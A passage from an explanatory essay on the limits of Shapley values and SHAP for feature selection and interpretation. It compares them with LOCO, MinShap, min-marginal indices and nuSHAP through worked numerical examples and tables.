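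Kumar and colleagues list things a data scientist might want to know, such as whether an error occurred in processing a feature, or whether the model would be more accurate without it. They doubt that Shapley values directly show either. Performance attribution has done fairly well at detecting processing errors, as with the swapped operating rooms, though someone still had to find out what had gone wrong. Dropping a feature and measuring the accuracy is a much more direct way to learn whether the model would be more accurate without it.

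### Which features to drop

Selecting the features with the largest shares can fail. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses small games to show why, including one about a shared taxi. Suppose three passengers live along the same road, with fares of 3, 7 and 10 dollars to their homes. The shared ride costs 10 dollars, and the Shapley shares are 1, 3 and 6 dollars. This splits the bill fairly, but the ride would cost 10 dollars even without the first two passengers. If the passengers were features and the fare were accuracy, dropping the first two would not reduce accuracy, even though together they have 40% of the credit.

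A small share can be just as misleading. Suppose a scale's zero drifts, so its reading x₁ is the true weight y minus the drift x₂, which is recorded. The drift alone gives no information about the weight, but adding it to the reading gives the weight exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation as an example of a suppressor variable, one that improves predictions without being related to the outcome.

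If the weight and the drift both have variance 1, refitting gives x₂ a quarter of R-squared, although dropping it would cost half. Here it is with some other examples:

| Feature | Refit share of R-squared | R-squared lost by dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| One of two exact copies of the cause | 50% | 0 |
| A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the cause | 40.5% | 0 |
| The drift of the scale | 25% | 50% |
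| One of ten bits, if y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1 | 10% | 100% |

(The percentages are of the full model's R-squared.)

A fixed-model attribution with marginal removal is even more misleading in the scale example. The model x₁ + x₂ predicts perfectly. Its average squared error is 1 with no features, 1 with the reading alone, 2 with the drift alone and 0 with both. The drift raises the error by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second, so its share is zero. Someone who deleted the drift because of that zero would lose half of R-squared after refitting the model, and all of it without refitting.

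### Leaving one feature out

The right-hand column of the table contains what statisticians call LOCO, for "leave out covariates". Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for squared error as

$$\psi_j=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\mu(X))^2\right]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)\left(R^2-R^2_{-j}\right)$$

where μ is the best prediction from all the features and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without feature j. The Shapley share is a weighted average of such differences over all the smaller models too. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why anyone should care about those models, most of which predict badly. They also complain that a share of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO value of 7.2 is the rise in squared error from dropping the feature. They conclude that Shapley values cost much more to compute and offer little beyond LOCO.

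This seems right for deciding whether to drop one feature, but LOCO can also mislead. If all the features are exact copies of each other, every LOCO value is zero, and a careless analyst might drop them all. Dropping one feature at a time and refitting before choosing the next avoids this.

Shapley shares go wrong with copies in another way. Suppose y is the sum of nine features plus noise, a tenth feature plays no part in y, and all ten are identical with variance 1. The explained variance is 81, and the tenth feature gets 8.1 of it. (For the general version of this case, the paper gives a share larger than the whole explained variance, which must be a slip.)

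Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a modified LOCO, which divides the LOCO value by the feature's remaining variance once the other features are known. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient. They also studied measures that remove the effect of correlation more thoroughly, but found that these introduce new biases, especially where data are sparse.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* turns the idea behind LOCO into a minimal axiom, under which a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information to the others. Shapley shares violate this axiom, and LOCO can too if the loss is too narrow. Suppose one feature sets the average of y and another sets only its spread. The second has a LOCO value of zero under squared error because it doesn't change the best guess, even though it would matter a great deal for forecasting the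 risk of an extreme outcome.

### Replacing the average with a minimum

Some recent proposals keep Shapley's comparisons but summarise them differently. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. In its example, which has the same structure as the taxi game, x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃, and x₃ affects y. The Shapley shares are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although x₃ alone predicts as well as all three features together. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly single out x₃.

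This works only if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The exclusive-or breaks that condition because each bit adds nothing alone but helps once the other is known. MinShap would therefore discard both bits, and it would also discard the drift of the scale. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assuming that independence never arises because effects happen to cancel, and that the outcome doesn't affect any of the features. They call the second assumption standard, but it is doubtful in medicine, where models often predict a disease from its symptoms.

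Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Min-Marginal Power Indices for Multi-Objective Feature Selection*, reduce each comparison to pass or fail. A coalition passes if a model refitted on its features keeps at least 95% of the full model's score. A feature is harmful if adding it turns at least one passing coalition into a failing one. It is decisive if adding it always turns a failing coalition into a passing one, and neutral otherwise.

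Anyone can check a "harmful" label because each one comes with a specific coalition, but one unlucky coalition is enough to produce the label. With eight features, each feature can join 128 coalitions, and in small datasets some will cross the threshold by chance. In a dataset on the age of abalone, the method flagged an average of 4.4 of the eight features, and in two of five runs a check on validation data rejected the proposed deletions.

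Across six datasets, Shi and Zhao removed 12.5% of the features with almost no loss of performance, but they found no significant difference between their method and simpler ones. On Madelon, a dataset full of irrelevant features, deleting features by their method gave an AUC of 0.792. Deleting the same number of features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP values gave 0.799, and deleting at random gave 0.714. So even an output attribution can be good enough for discarding clearly irrelevant features, and the choice of deletion rule may matter less than checking the result on new data.

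### Other ways to divide the same total

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom that really matters for explanations, since it requires the shares to add up to the quantity of interest. Dropping the other axioms leaves two large families of rules. In one, the analyst chooses how much weight to give each order of the features. In the other, the analyst chooses how to divide each interaction among the features involved. Shapley's rule belongs to both, since it weights all orders equally and splits each interaction equally.

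*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) belongs to the first family because it gives zero weight to orders that put effects before their causes. Proportional marginal effects can differ considerably from Shapley shares. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, and ignores a third, x₃, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. All three have variance 1. With conditional removal, the Shapley shares of the output's variance are about 30%, 50% and 20%, while the proportional rule gives 50%, 50% and 0%. If the model is the best possible one, these are also shares of the variance it explains.

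None of these rules solves the exclusive-or problem, because any two shares that add up to one bit fail to show that both features are necessary.

### The case against SHAP scores

The most determined criticism of SHAP comes from Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues, who object to the value function rather than Shapley's rule. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simple example. A model has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, with all combinations equally common. If x₁ is 1, the model predicts 1. If x₁ is 0, it predicts 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0.

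Take the case where both features are 1. The prediction is 1 because x₁ is 1, and x₂ makes no difference. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. The table shows the partial predictions, along with squared errors for two possible outcomes:

| Features known | Prediction | Squared error if y = 1 | Squared error if y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 1.5625 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
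| x₂ | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) notes that earlier work justified SHAP scores on the grounds that a feature with no influence would get zero. This is its reply to the objection that SHAP measures something other than whether a feature can change the prediction. In the example, the 0.25 arises because x₂ influences the model when x₁ is 0, and SHAP includes those cases in its averages. The number is still just as misleading to someone asking about this case.

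Using a loss does not reliably fix the problem. If y is 1, x₁ gets the whole improvement of 0.0625 and x₂ gets nothing, which is sensible. But if y is 2, x₂ gets 0.5 out of a total improvement of 0.5625. The criticism therefore also applies to LossSHAP for single cases.

This objection is much weaker for averages over a dataset. If the model is correct for all four combinations, x₁ gets a third of the explained variance and x₂ gets two thirds. This split is reasonable because x₂ changes the prediction by 2 in half of all cases.

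Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Their software, nuSHAP, estimates such scores by sampling. They overstate the difference between its rankings and SHAP's when they report essentially no correlation. The average overlap between the two methods' top features, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for a simple dataset of iris flowers.

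The new value function does not use the true outcome, so it treats a guaranteed mistake the same as a guaranteed success. It could still help explain errors if an analyst applied it only to misclassified cases. The scores would then show which features were enough to force the wrong answer, though not how much each contributed to the average loss.

### Reading shares as causes

A negative share means that the model's use of a feature raised the loss on these data, not that changing the feature in the world would help. In the hospital data, the ablation feature began to raise the model's error because the procedure had become faster, which is no reason for the hospital to perform fewer ablations.

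A lower loss also doesn't mean a better outcome. A model that correctly predicts a slow recovery has a low loss, but the patient still recovers slowly. Nor does a share show whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has variance 1. A person with x = 1 has a SHAP value of +2, but their score of 2 is already the maximum, so changing x in either direction would lower it.

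Haufe and colleagues show that many popular methods, including Shapley values, can give importance to suppressors, and they argue that this makes the methods unreliable for scientific discovery or for choosing treatments. Giving a suppressor credit for performance is correct, because including the scale's drift improves the predictions. But it does not follow that drift is related to weight, or that adjusting the scale would change an object's weight.

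Stronger conclusions need further assumptions:

| Conclusion about x₂ | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model's use of x₂ raised the loss on these cases | A stated baseline and removal rule |
| It will go on raising the loss | Future cases that resemble these |
| Fixing x₂ at its average would lower the loss | The same, and a comparison made with all the other features present |
| A positive share means that x₂ alone is related to the outcome | For example, independent features, an additive model and squared error |
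| Changing x₂ in the world would change the outcome | Evidence that x₂ is a cause, no unmeasured common causes, and a relation that still holds when someone sets x₂ deliberately |

The last row is by far the most demanding. Haufe and colleagues cite work showing that recommending changes to inputs generally requires complete knowledge of how the data arise, which observation alone cannot provide. An analyst with that knowledge can estimate the effect of x₂ on the outcome directly. If x₂ is a cause in the running example, raising it by 1 in deployment lowers y by 1, but nobody could infer that effect from its share of −3.
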